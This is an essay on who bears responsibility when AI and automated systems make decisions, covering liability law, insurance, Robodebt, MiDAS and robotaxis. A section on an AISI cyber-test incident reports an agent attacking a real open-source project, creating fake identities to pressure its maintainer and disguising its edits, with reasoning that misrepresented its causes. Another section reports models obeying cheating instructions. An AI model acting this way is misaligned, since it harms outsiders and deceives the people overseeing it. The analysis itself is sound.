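When an automated system fails, the human nearest to it sometimes takes too much of the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

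One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice flying by hand at that altitude stalled the aircraft. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes and gave less attention to the automation that had left them unprepared.

The operator may still have done something wrong. Vasquez was looking at her phone when her job was to watch the road. A crumple zone is unfair because the operator's share of the blame exceeds their share of the control. A caseworker who confirms four hundred refusals in a four-hour afternoon has 36 seconds for each. If the agency disciplines the caseworker when one refusal proves wrong, it punishes them for a workload it set. But a reviewer who could never be at fault would have less reason to read the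 file, so the agency might hold caseworkers to what a careful person could have noticed in the time available and take responsibility for the other errors itself.

### Asking for a result without asking how

People at the top can have the opposite advantage, because they can tell a system what result they want without asking for the wrongdoing that produces it. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on whether this makes people cheat more.

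Participants rolled a die in private ten times and received one cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2 and so on, so they could earn more by lying. When they reported the rolls themselves, about 95 per cent were honest. Others delegated the reports to a machine. About 75 per cent of those who had to write an explicit rule for each number chose honest reporting, as did about half of those who trained the machine by choosing a set of example reports. Among those who only had to turn a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15 per cent were honest. The results were nearly the same when participants could choose whether to delegate.

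The effect may be smaller in a business than it was with the dial. Lying was the only way to increase profit from the die, so anyone who understood the game knew that the profit setting meant lying. A manager who tells a system to raise profits can at least hope it will do so honestly.

Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language for either a human or a language model. In the die game, there was no evidence that people asked the model to cheat more than they asked the human to. In a second game, about declaring income for tax, the difference was small. People wanted models to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and human agents to declare 85.0 per cent. The difference in obedience was larger. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The models carried out about 60 per cent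 in the tax game and 95 per cent in the die game. An explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the user's instructions, reduced the models' compliance most.

The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all long out of date, so those percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The findings about people will probably stay relevant for longer, although very little money was at stake. These findings suggest that a record of instructions won't always identify a dishonest principal. A written rule to "report 6 whatever the roll" is strong evidence of intent, but someone who set a dial to "maximize profit" can claim to have expected something else. A court could ask what a reasonable person would have expected the system to do with that goal.

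### What the victim must prove

Suppose a hospital lets an AI system set drug doses, and an overdose injures a patient. Whether the patient receives compensation depends heavily on what they have to prove.

Under negligence law, people must pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. California law, as the California Legislature (2025) summarises it, makes people responsible for injuries caused by their want of "ordinary care or skill". The patient would have to show what the hospital or developer should have done differently, which may require test results that only those two have. If both took reasonable care, the patient gets nothing, however bad the error was.

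An employer is usually liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer chose and supervised them carefully. This rule doesn't extend automatically to an AI system, which can't commit a legal wrong. In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission recommended a similar rule for organisations that use autonomous technology in place of human helpers. The technology would have to meet the standard for people until machines were better than people, and after that the standard of comparable technology. Under the human standard, a hospital would have to pay if its system set a dose that would have been negligent coming from a doctor.

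Strict product liability makes the manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product, even if no one was careless. The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective.

| Rule | Who pays | What the patient must prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Whoever was careless | A duty of care, a lack of reasonable care, and harm that resulted from it | Finding out what the hospital or developer did |
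| Employer-style liability | Hospital | A dose that fell below the required standard, and harm that resulted from it | Choosing the standard for a machine |
| Strict product liability | Manufacturer | A defect, and harm that resulted from it | Showing that a system with some unavoidable errors is defective |

If the dosing system makes fewer serious errors than doctors do, a court might reasonably find that it is as safe as the public can expect and therefore not defective. The injured patient could then lose under strict product liability but win under the employer-style rule, because no careful doctor would have given that dose. Employer-style liability also fits the deployer's role, since the deployer decides how widely to use the system and how much to check it. But a small deployer may have to pay for a flaw that only the developer could have fixed.

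### The EU directives

The EU has chosen strict liability for defective AI products. The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the new Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and AI developers as manufacturers. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the software's defects.

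According to the directive's preamble, which directly addresses the responsibility gap, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. But the manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect could not have been discovered with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. Ignorance within the company is no excuse. Some harm from novel AI behaviour could therefore go uncompensated, although member states may remove this defence for particular kinds of product.

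Other provisions help victims who lack records. Once the patient has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. A court will also presume a defect if the product cannot keep the logs the law requires. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

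The directive's main limit is the kind of harm it covers. An individual can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy are not enough by themselves. The injured patient would have a claim, but the warehouse worker who loses an allowance would not, unless the refusal also made them ill. Wrongly refused loans, jobs and benefits mostly fall outside the directive, although decisions about them are among the most common that organisations delegate.

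Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to the text published on Lexaris, a legislation-monitoring service. The new rules cover only products that reach the market or enter service after that date, and the 1985 directive still governs earlier ones. Whether software was a product under the 1985 directive was disputed, so two patients with identical injuries could have different rights because one hospital's system came into use a month before the other's.

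An update or continuous learning can bring an older system under the new rules if it substantially modifies the system. Where product safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its original risk assessment, and creates or increases a hazard. A manufacturer that listed many possible changes in that assessment might therefore keep a much-altered system under the old rules.

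The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people bring fault-based claims under national law, including claims over discrimination and claims against deployers. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal matters most to people whose losses the product directive doesn't cover, such as a job applicant rejected by a biased system. They must rely on discrimination, data protection and negligence law. Someone wrongly refused benefits may have even fewer options, since English courts, for example, have been reluctant to let claimants sue officials for carelessness when they can appeal instead.

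### California's AB 316

In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and it rejected that argument.

California has now put a similar answer into law. Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, enacted as AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Announcing the bill's signing, the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell (2025), who wrote the bill, referred to cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm. The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted".

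The victim of an AI system still has to prove negligence or some other basis for liability. A defendant may still argue that something else caused the harm, that it was not foreseeable, or that another party was more at fault. So although a developer can't defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own, it can argue, sometimes from the same facts, that no reasonable company would have expected an agent to act that way. AB 316 rejects the conclusion of the responsibility-gap argument but lets defendants use its premise about foresight. That defence should weaken as companies report more incidents, because each report makes the next incident easier to foresee.

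### The precaution that a small firm skips

A right to compensation is worth little against a firm that can't pay. It also gives such a firm too little reason to be careful, which economists call the judgment-proof problem.

Suppose a firm's AI system has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a loss of 10 million, and a precaution costing 50,000 a year would cut the chance to 0.2 per cent. The precaution would reduce the expected annual loss from 100,000 to 20,000. This saving of 80,000 is more than the precaution costs, so a firm that would have to pay the whole loss would take the precaution.

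Now suppose the firm has only 5 million. It can't lose more than that, so its own expected payment falls from 50,000 to 10,000. The precaution saves the firm 40,000 and costs 50,000, and the firm skips it. In general, a firm that cares only about its average costs takes a precaution if:

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × min(*L*, *A*) > *c*

Here *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the chances of the loss without and with the precaution, *L* is the loss, *A* is what the firm can pay, and *c* is the cost of the precaution. With these numbers, the precaution is worthwhile for the firm only if it can pay at least 6.25 million.

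The calculation assumes strict liability. Under a perfectly enforced negligence rule, taking the precaution would free the firm from all liability. This would save the firm 50,000, leaving it indifferent between taking the precaution and not taking it. But if victims could prove the missing precaution only half the time, taking the precaution would save the firm only 25,000.

Insurance can correct the incentive. Suppose an insurer that covers the full 10 million charges exactly what it expects to pay out, and can check whether the firm has taken the precaution. The firm then has four choices:

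| Choice | Precaution | Premium | Expected payment by the firm | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance, no precaution | 0 | 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| No insurance, precaution | 50,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| Insurance, no precaution | 0 | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Insurance, precaution | 50,000 | 20,000 | 0 | 70,000 |

An insured firm takes the precaution because it reduces the premium by 80,000. But if the firm is free to choose, it will go without both insurance and the precaution, because its victims bear half of the expected loss and its own share is only 50,000. The case for compulsory insurance is that it would reduce the combined cost of the precaution and the expected harm from 100,000 to 70,000 and fully compensate victims, although it would cost the firm an extra 20,000 a year.

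Insurance encourages precaution only if the insurer can tell careful firms from careless ones. If every firm pays the same premium, taking precautions saves a firm nothing. To tell firms apart, insurers would need access to logs and test results, and they have little past experience for pricing a new kind of system.

A bigger problem for insurers is that many firms could fail at once. If 1,000 such firms use unrelated systems and skip the precaution, an insurer can expect about ten losses a year, and its 100 million in premiums will roughly cover them. If they all use the same model and one flaw affects every firm at once, the insurer may see no losses for decades and then owe 10 billion. The average annual loss is the same, but few insurers could survive the bad year. American nuclear operators face a similar risk of rare, enormous losses, and the law requires them to buy insurance and to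 contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. AI developers could set up a similar fund, perhaps with the state covering losses above its limit.

The EU's product directive forbids national caps on liability but does not require manufacturers to carry insurance. If a liable firm is insolvent, member states can choose to compensate victims from a special scheme. Insurance is already normally compulsory for cars, and Britain's self-driving law makes the insurer pay the victim first.

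### A test that reached real people

A test at the AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026 raised many of these questions. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 attempts by seven models to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. In ten attempts, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

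In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure one of the people who maintain it into accepting the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the tests within an hour. It found no evidence of real-world harm.

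AISI had the records it needed to reconstruct events and published several contributing causes. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Some prompts contained a mistake that led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going out of bounds. But the agent also misbehaved in other attempts with correct instructions, so the mistake is only part of the explanation.

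The agent's written reasoning was a poor guide to what caused the incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. An investigator who relied on the reasoning alone might have attributed the whole incident to an honest mistake. Models from other developers behaved similarly, which makes it less likely that the cause lay only in Anthropic's training.

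AISI is the most obvious party to hold responsible for the test conditions. It had judged the risk of internet access acceptable with earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. It also had no monitoring designed to catch such behaviour as it happened. In a later post, AISI (2026) accepts that a test environment must prevent harm even when the model behaves unexpectedly.

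Anthropic can be held responsible for the model's tendency to act this way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the safeguards it uses on general-release models were off. That is a fair defence against a complaint that the model could hack, since the test was meant to measure this. It's a weaker defence against a complaint that the model deceived strangers, because AISI had expected the model's training to prevent this without a specific instruction. Responsibility would be divided differently for three other incidents, described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in which nobody had meant to give Claude models internet access. The models reached real systems because of a misconfiguration in an outside evaluator's environment.

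Nobody at either organisation seems to have intended the deception, so crimes that require intent would be hard to charge. This is the narrow kind of responsibility gap. People can be held responsible for letting the deception happen, but there may be nobody to punish as the deceiver.

The maintainer could easily have ended up in a moral crumple zone. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. If the maintainer had approved the code, the project's users might have blamed that person, who had never agreed to take part in a test.

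Nobody had much to pay, because courts don't usually award damages for a stranger's annoyance or wasted time. If the maintainer had accepted the code and it had erased someone's family photographs, the owner could have claimed negligence. The owner would then have had to show that AISI owed a duty of care to people it had never dealt with, and that it failed to take reasonable care. AISI's report would be useful evidence of the failure, but the duty would be harder to establish.

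A rule like the one that makes employers liable for their employees would make the claim much easier. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an employee who leaked colleagues' data out of a personal grudge. The agent attacked the project to complete the task AISI had set, not out of a grudge, so AISI would probably have to pay under such a rule. The money would come from taxpayers because AISI is part of a government department.

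The EU's new directive would not help the owner, because the United Kingdom is outside the EU and the test took place before the cut-off date. A later European victim's claim might also fail, because a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that it never placed the product on the market, and AISI says the models were not commercially available in the form it tested. If the owner sued Anthropic in California, AB 316 would prevent the company from arguing that Mythos 5 had acted autonomously. Anthropic could still argue that AISI was more at fault, or that nobody could have foreseen the attack. Now that AISI has published its findings, any developer or tester would find it much harder to argue that another attack of this kind was unforeseeable.

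## Whether the rules have to come before the delegation

After something goes wrong, people can often agree on a rule that nobody had thought to write beforehand. They disagree about whether to wait for such rules before letting an AI system make decisions. Some think delegation is improper until the law has settled who may delegate a decision and who is responsible for errors. Others would start delegating with just one default rule about who pays for errors. A third group would start immediately and let courts and regulators learn from what happens.

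### The case for each position

The best argument for settling the rules first is that, until they are settled, people bear a risk they haven't agreed to. An agency that automates its decisions saves money immediately, while the people it wrongly refuses are harmed by its errors. Once the savings are in its budget, the agency has little reason to help write rules that might reduce them. In The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, Patricia Sparrow, who runs an Australian organisation for older people, objects to governments that automate important decisions now while "promising to work out the rules tomorrow".

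Supporters of a default rule can reply that a complete set of rules would take years to write and still miss something. *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*, an article in the newsletter Changing Lanes, states one such rule in its title. Under this rule, nobody has to predict how the system will fail. The victim knows whom to ask for money, and the company that must pay has a reason to find and fix the fault. But the rule settles only who pays, so an agency that promises to compensate people still can't automate a decision if its statute doesn't allow it.

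Supporters of delegating before the rules are written argue that legislators are bad at predicting how a new technology will fail, whereas courts see real cases with evidence from both sides. They add that waiting can do harm. Suppose a system prevents *b* injuries a year compared with people doing the same job, and writing the rules takes *T* years. Waiting then results in *bT* injuries that the system would have prevented, and starting early is better if this exceeds the harm that the rules would have prevented in those years.

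Much of the disagreement is about *b*. People who want to start at once tend to be thinking of a car that drives better than people do, while those who want to wait tend to be thinking of a benefits system that decides worse than caseworkers. In the second case *b* is negative, so waiting does no harm. An organisation rarely knows *b* until it has used the system, at least in a trial.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

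Britain has gone furthest in settling liability before it lets vehicles drive themselves. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government may authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally without a person monitoring it. A company, which the Act calls the authorised self-driving entity, is then responsible for how the vehicle drives. Vehicles that don't need anyone in a position to take over must also have a licensed operator to oversee them.

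The Act calls the person in the driving seat a "user-in-charge" when an authorised self-driving feature is engaged and the person could control the vehicle but isn't doing so. The law firm Shakespeare Martineau explains that this person can claim immunity for offences arising from the way the vehicle is driven, and that the company is primarily responsible instead. If the car ran a red light, for example, the regulator would pursue the company. This immunity removes the moral crumple zone that the safety driver in Tempe was in. But it ends if the car asks the person to take over and they fail to do so in time, so they still can't safely fall asleep at the wheel.

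Most of this was not yet in operation in late 2026. The published text marks the user-in-charge provisions as "prospective", and the government aims to implement the Act in 2027, according to its *Automated Vehicles Act Implementation Programme*. The main part already in force is Part 5, on permits for passenger services, although Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks legislation, lists a few exceptions within it. Restrictions on marketing driver-assistance systems as self-driving start on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*. The 2018 law that makes insurers pay victims first is already in force.

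London's first commercial robotaxi service does not use the new permits. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reports that Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers on 3 September. Their cars are licensed as ordinary private hire vehicles, so a licensed driver must sit behind the wheel and remain legally responsible for the whole journey, even while the software drives. This leaves the driver in much the position that Parliament meant to change. The government has not authorised the cars under the Act, so the driver is not a user-in-charge and would have no immunity even if the user-in-charge provisions were in force.

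Driverless trials have been possible under the permit scheme since 15 May, but by early September no operator had completed even the first stage of the process in London. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) explains that the government grants the permit but needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. Responsibility for crashes had been settled, but in October the authority had still not given a date for publishing guidance on how it would decide whether to consent.

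No real crash has yet tested the Act's liability rules, so nobody can tell how well they work. How much harm this caution has done depends on how safe the cars would have been. If they drive much better than people, some Londoners have suffered injuries that an earlier start would have prevented, though none of them can know that theirs was one. The committee was not convinced that safety results from American cities would apply to London's complicated roads. The law is also not the only cause of the delay, since Wayve and its competitors are still testing their cars in London.

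### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme compared benefit records with tax records to find people the government had overpaid. The tax records usually gave income for a whole year, but benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The scheme therefore divided the year's income evenly across the fortnights and treated the average as the person's actual income in each one.

A student might earn 26,000 Australian dollars in half a year of work, then claim an allowance for the other half and truthfully report no income. Averaged over the whole year, the student's earnings are 1,000 dollars a fortnight. If the allowance fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100 a fortnight, the system would calculate an overpayment of 450 dollars for each of the 13 fortnights on the allowance, and demand 5,850 dollars from someone who owed nothing. The student would also have to disprove the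 debt, although the law required the government to prove it.

The automated Robodebt scheme raised 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people, according to Carney's *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026). It raised 20,000 debts a week, about as many as officials had previously raised by hand in a year. At the old pace, raising 794,000 debts would have taken almost 40 years. If courts and tribunals take several years to stop a bad practice, the delay may be tolerable when officials work by hand, but automation can multiply the damage done in that time.

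Australia had settled a good deal in advance. Its legislation set out how to calculate benefits, a deeming clause made a named official responsible for automated decisions, and people could appeal to a tribunal. The tribunal decided individual cases correctly. Carney reports about 210 first-level decisions against the scheme, none of which the government appealed. An appeal would have led to a public ruling that officials might have had to apply to everyone. By accepting its defeats, the government kept each ruling private and limited to one person, and a royal commission later found that it had done so deliberately. The scheme continued despite these rulings, which is a problem for the view that rules can be learned from experience.

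The Federal Court held the method unlawful in November 2019, more than three years after the scheme began. The government had to repay or write off 1.75 billion dollars, and later compensation raised the total to about 2.4 billion. The court approved the last 475 million of that compensation only in June 2026. Taxpayers eventually bore the cost, but only after welfare recipients had paid, some with money they needed for rent.

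The Australian government broke existing law with Robodebt, so the scheme does not prove that governments need special laws before they use AI. It used simple arithmetic, and Carney thinks it a stretch to call it automated decision-making. The same method would have been unlawful if officials had applied it by hand, because an annual average does not prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. Automation increased the number of victims and removed the staff who might have asked for payslips, but another statute would have helped only if someone had been able to enforce it.

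### The framework that still hasn't arrived

In July 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended a legal framework for automated decisions in government and a body to monitor them. The government accepted both. Parliament then fixed parts of the appeals system. A new tribunal can publish important first-level rulings and refer recurring problems to ministers, which makes it harder for the government to hide a series of losses.

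The framework itself progressed much more slowly. The government consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) shows that the government was still "considering the development" of a framework in August 2025. In July 2026 the government announced that the attorney-general would lead the work, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

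Meanwhile, agencies continued to automate. In November 2025 the health department made a new tool compulsory for deciding how much support older people receive at home. Human assessors collected the information, but they could not overrule the result even when they thought it wrong. iTnews reports that a Senate inquiry heard of 834 requests for internal review. After complaints, an ombudsman's investigation and a revolt in the Senate, the government allowed corrections, but only to results that were "clearly incorrect". This is good evidence for the worry that a government will put off writing rules once its system is running.

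More than three years after the Royal Commission reported, Australia still had no general framework. Kate Chaney's September bill would create one. According to her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), agencies would have to disclose where they use automation, let people override high-risk decisions and offer a fast review. The bill would also set up a public register of automated systems, overseen by the Commonwealth Ombudsman. The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is developing its own safeguards, according to Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026).

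Even people who would rather delegate first and regulate later have reason to want the register, because courts can't learn from errors if the people affected don't know that a computer made them. iTnews describes a review of 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions, only four of which disclosed on their websites that they did so.

Carney nevertheless doubts that rules made in advance would prevent another Robodebt. A government that wants quick savings is unlikely to announce its plans early, design them with welfare recipients or test them in a small pilot. It could also legislate for the automation it wants, as the Australian government did in this year's NDIS bill. Carney therefore argues for stronger oversight of systems already in use, including new regulatory bodies. Carney's objection to relying on rules alone is serious, although a government that must legislate at least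 has to defend its plan in Parliament.

### Michigan's false fraud accusations

Michigan's unemployment agency automated the more serious judgement of whether a claimant had committed fraud. Between October 2013 and August 2015, its MiDAS system produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reports that an initial state review found a 93 per cent error rate. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000. That is lower than the 46,500 that a 93 per cent error rate would give for 50,000 cases, possibly because the figures cover slightly different groups.

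The 93 per cent is the share of accusations that were wrong. That share can be very high even if a system clears most honest people. Suppose 10,000 of a million claimants commit fraud, and a system catches 3,500 of them but also accuses 46,500 honest claimants. It has cleared 95 per cent of the honest claimants, yet 93 per cent of its accusations are false. An agency that tested only how often its system cleared honest people might have thought the system was ready.

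People lost their benefits and then their wages and tax refunds. Some went bankrupt or lost their homes. According to Carr, when lawyers challenged the accusations, neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for them.

The constitution already barred the state from taking people's property without due process before the state automated its decisions. But nobody had settled whether victims could claim damages from the state for breaking this rule. They sued in 2015, and the state fought the claim for years. Michigan Public (2022) notes that Dana Nessel had called the agency's conduct "egregious" while campaigning to become attorney general, but appealed the case to the Michigan Supreme Court once in office. The court ruled in the summer of 2022 that the victims could receive compensation.

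The state then agreed to pay 20 million US dollars to about 3,000 people, an average of roughly 6,700 each. Most of the 40,000 received none of it. A judge approved the settlement in January 2024, almost nine years after the case began. The state had earlier refunded money it had wrongly collected, but many people had spent their refunds on legal fees. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reports that the legislature had set aside the 20 million, so taxpayers paid here too.

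The litigation did produce a useful rule. Someone in Michigan wrongly accused by a future system will not have to spend seven years establishing that damages are possible. But the burden of establishing that rule fell on people who had not chosen it, including some of the poorest in the state, who had just lost their income.

### Robotaxis in the United States

Robotaxis are the best example of delegation that began before lawmakers wrote special liability rules. Someone injured by a Waymo car in California relies on much the same law as someone injured by any other product or driver. One injured cyclist has sued Waymo and its parent company, Alphabet, for negligence and strict product liability, among other claims, in InstaLaw's *Complaint for Monetary and Punitive Damages* (2025).

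However, a 2012 California law required the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to regulate both testing and public use of the cars, as the department explains. Waymo tested with a safety driver from 2014 and received a permit for driverless testing in October 2018, six months after the rules for public deployment took effect. California settled who could give permission and left most questions of liability to the courts. This let it gather evidence about *b* in stages, at first with a person ready to intervene.

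The results so far are very good. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Over that distance, its cars had about 3 crashes causing serious injury or death, while average human drivers on similar streets would have had about 58, so the cars had 95 per cent fewer. They also had 841 fewer crashes causing any injury, a reduction of 82 per cent.

Waymo calculated these figures itself, although it drew on crash reports that it must file with the federal government. The injury figure for human drivers is adjusted for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent. The comparison also leaves out freeways, which is a more important limit. According to Quartz (2026), the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

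At this rate, 100 million miles of Waymo driving means about 310 fewer injury crashes. Those crashes would have happened if a demand for complete liability rules had delayed that many miles. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because robotaxis also drive empty and some of their passengers would otherwise have taken a bus. Even so, this strongly supports starting early with a system that is actually safer.

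Waymo's cars had more trouble on freeways. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November 2026 in which they entered closed lanes, and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state's motor vehicle department called the driving an "imminent hazard" and barred Waymo from California's freeways starting 11 November. Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere. It also recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles twice, once because they entered closed lanes and once because they did not reliably stay stopped when police signalled them to.

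A fault shared by every car calls for a recall of the whole fleet, but a software update can repair all the cars at once, if it works. In November federal regulators opened an inquiry into whether a 2025 recall had stopped Waymo's cars from illegally passing stopped school buses (Chen 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*).

The same legal approach has given worse results with other companies. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. The state suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later and accused the company of withholding part of the video. In Austin, Changing Lanes counts 15 reported crashes in about 800,000 miles of Tesla's robotaxi service up to mid-March 2026, a rate about four times Tesla's own figure for minor collisions by human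 drivers. That comparison is rough, because robotaxi companies must report bumps that a human driver would ignore. But Waymo has driven 21 million miles in the same city, so its good record is due more to the company than to the law.

Experience has also improved California's rules. In 2026 the state let police cite driverless cars for traffic violations, as described in California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. The new rules also let emergency officials order a company to keep its cars out of an area or move them within two minutes. Legislators in 2012 probably would not have thought of such orders. But the need to cite driverless cars could have been foreseen without much experience, and the state took eight years from its first deployment rules to allow it.

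Robotaxis raise the same problem as the hospital's dosing system, whose good record could defeat an injured patient's claim. McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026) discusses a car that braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before it hit a child. Waymo used a model to estimate that a human driver would have hit the child at about 14. A jury that believed this estimate could find for Waymo, but a rule that the company always pays would still compensate the child. Taken literally, the rule would also make Waymo pay when a drunk driver ran into one of its cars, so a legislature would need to limit it to harm the robotaxi helped cause.

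### What the four cases can show

Four cases can't establish which order of events works best. Robodebt and MiDAS became famous because they failed, whereas few people have heard of the systems that calculate benefits correctly every day. Britain's rules have barely begun to operate. The cases also differ in several respects that could explain the results without any help from the timing of the rules:

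| Case | What a mistake can do to one person | How easily a victim can get compensation | Who can order the system to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's self-driving vehicles | Injure or kill | Designed to be easy, because an insurer pays first | A regulator |
| Robodebt | Create a false debt | Hard without a test case or class action | The government that expected the savings |
| MiDAS | Take wages and lead to bankruptcy | Very hard before 2022 | The agency making the accusations |
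| Robotaxis | Injure or kill | Possible through ordinary injury claims | State and federal regulators |

Having a rich company plainly answerable for the cars does not by itself explain why the robotaxi companies did better. Australia and Michigan were richer than most companies, and nobody doubted who had sent the demands. A default rule that "the government pays" would have changed little there unless people could also claim the money without years of litigation.

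The last column of the table may explain more. California's regulator did not profit from Waymo's rides and could change the company's permit two days after the latest incidents. Mistakes on a freeway are also easy to see, and one driver's video of a Waymo trying to pass the police spread widely. The benefits agencies judged their own systems, expected to gain from continuing, and dealt with each victim by private letter. Outside regulators might have stopped them sooner, though Australia's ombudsman had strong powers during Robodebt and did not use them fully.

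Delegating before the rules are settled is therefore easiest to defend when errors are visible, victims can get compensation and someone independent can stop the system. Waymo's freeway service came close to meeting those conditions, while MiDAS met none. The case for waiting is much stronger for a benefits agency, which should at least establish beforehand that it has the legal power to automate, that it will correct similar cases after a successful appeal, and that an outside body can halt the system. It does not need to wait for courts to decide every question of fault, as long as it commits to compensating the people it wrongly refuses in the meantime.

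## How delay limits later regulation

A government that automates first and regulates later assumes that it will still be able to regulate. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, questioned this assumption in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that while a technology is new, people can easily change it but can't yet tell what harm it will do. By the time they can tell, so much depends on it that change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming". One of his examples is the car. An early royal commission in Britain thought the worst problem with cars was dust from unsurfaced roads. By the time traffic and fumes mattered more, people had built whole towns around driving.

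Writers on AI often use Collingridge's dilemma to argue for early rules. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) supports the argument with thalidomide, a drug that caused severe abnormalities in more than 10,000 babies before the United States tightened its testing laws. It also cites aviation, where a passenger's chance of a fatal crash on each departure was 1 in 25,000 in the United States and Canada in 1959 and has since fallen to about 1 in 29 million in the United States and Europe.

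Aviation also offers evidence that late regulation can work. Regulators wrote many of its safety rules after crashes, when the industry was already large, though better engines also improved safety. Late rules worked because investigators had flight recorders to study and regulators could ground one type of aircraft while airlines flew others. Eguiluz and colleagues accept that Collingridge did not think the dilemma insurmountable. He advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. The damage from delay therefore depends on what a government loses while it waits, and some losses are much better documented than others.

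### Systems that escape the new rule

A legacy exemption excludes systems already in use from a new law, so delay can increase the number of systems the law never covers. Article 111 of the EU's AI Act contains such an exemption, which the EU widened this year when it adopted the AI part of its Digital Omnibus package.

Under the text that the European Union adopted on 8 July 2026, the Act applies to a high-risk system that entered the market or service before the high-risk duties begin only if its design later changes significantly. The Act's outright bans cover older systems regardless. The original cut-off was 2 August 2026, as Abreu Advogados' *Opinion on the Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* notes. The new text ties the cut-off to the start of the duties and postpones that start, so both dates move together:

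| Kind of high-risk system | Duties now begin, and the exemption closes | Later than the old cut-off by | When exempt systems must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
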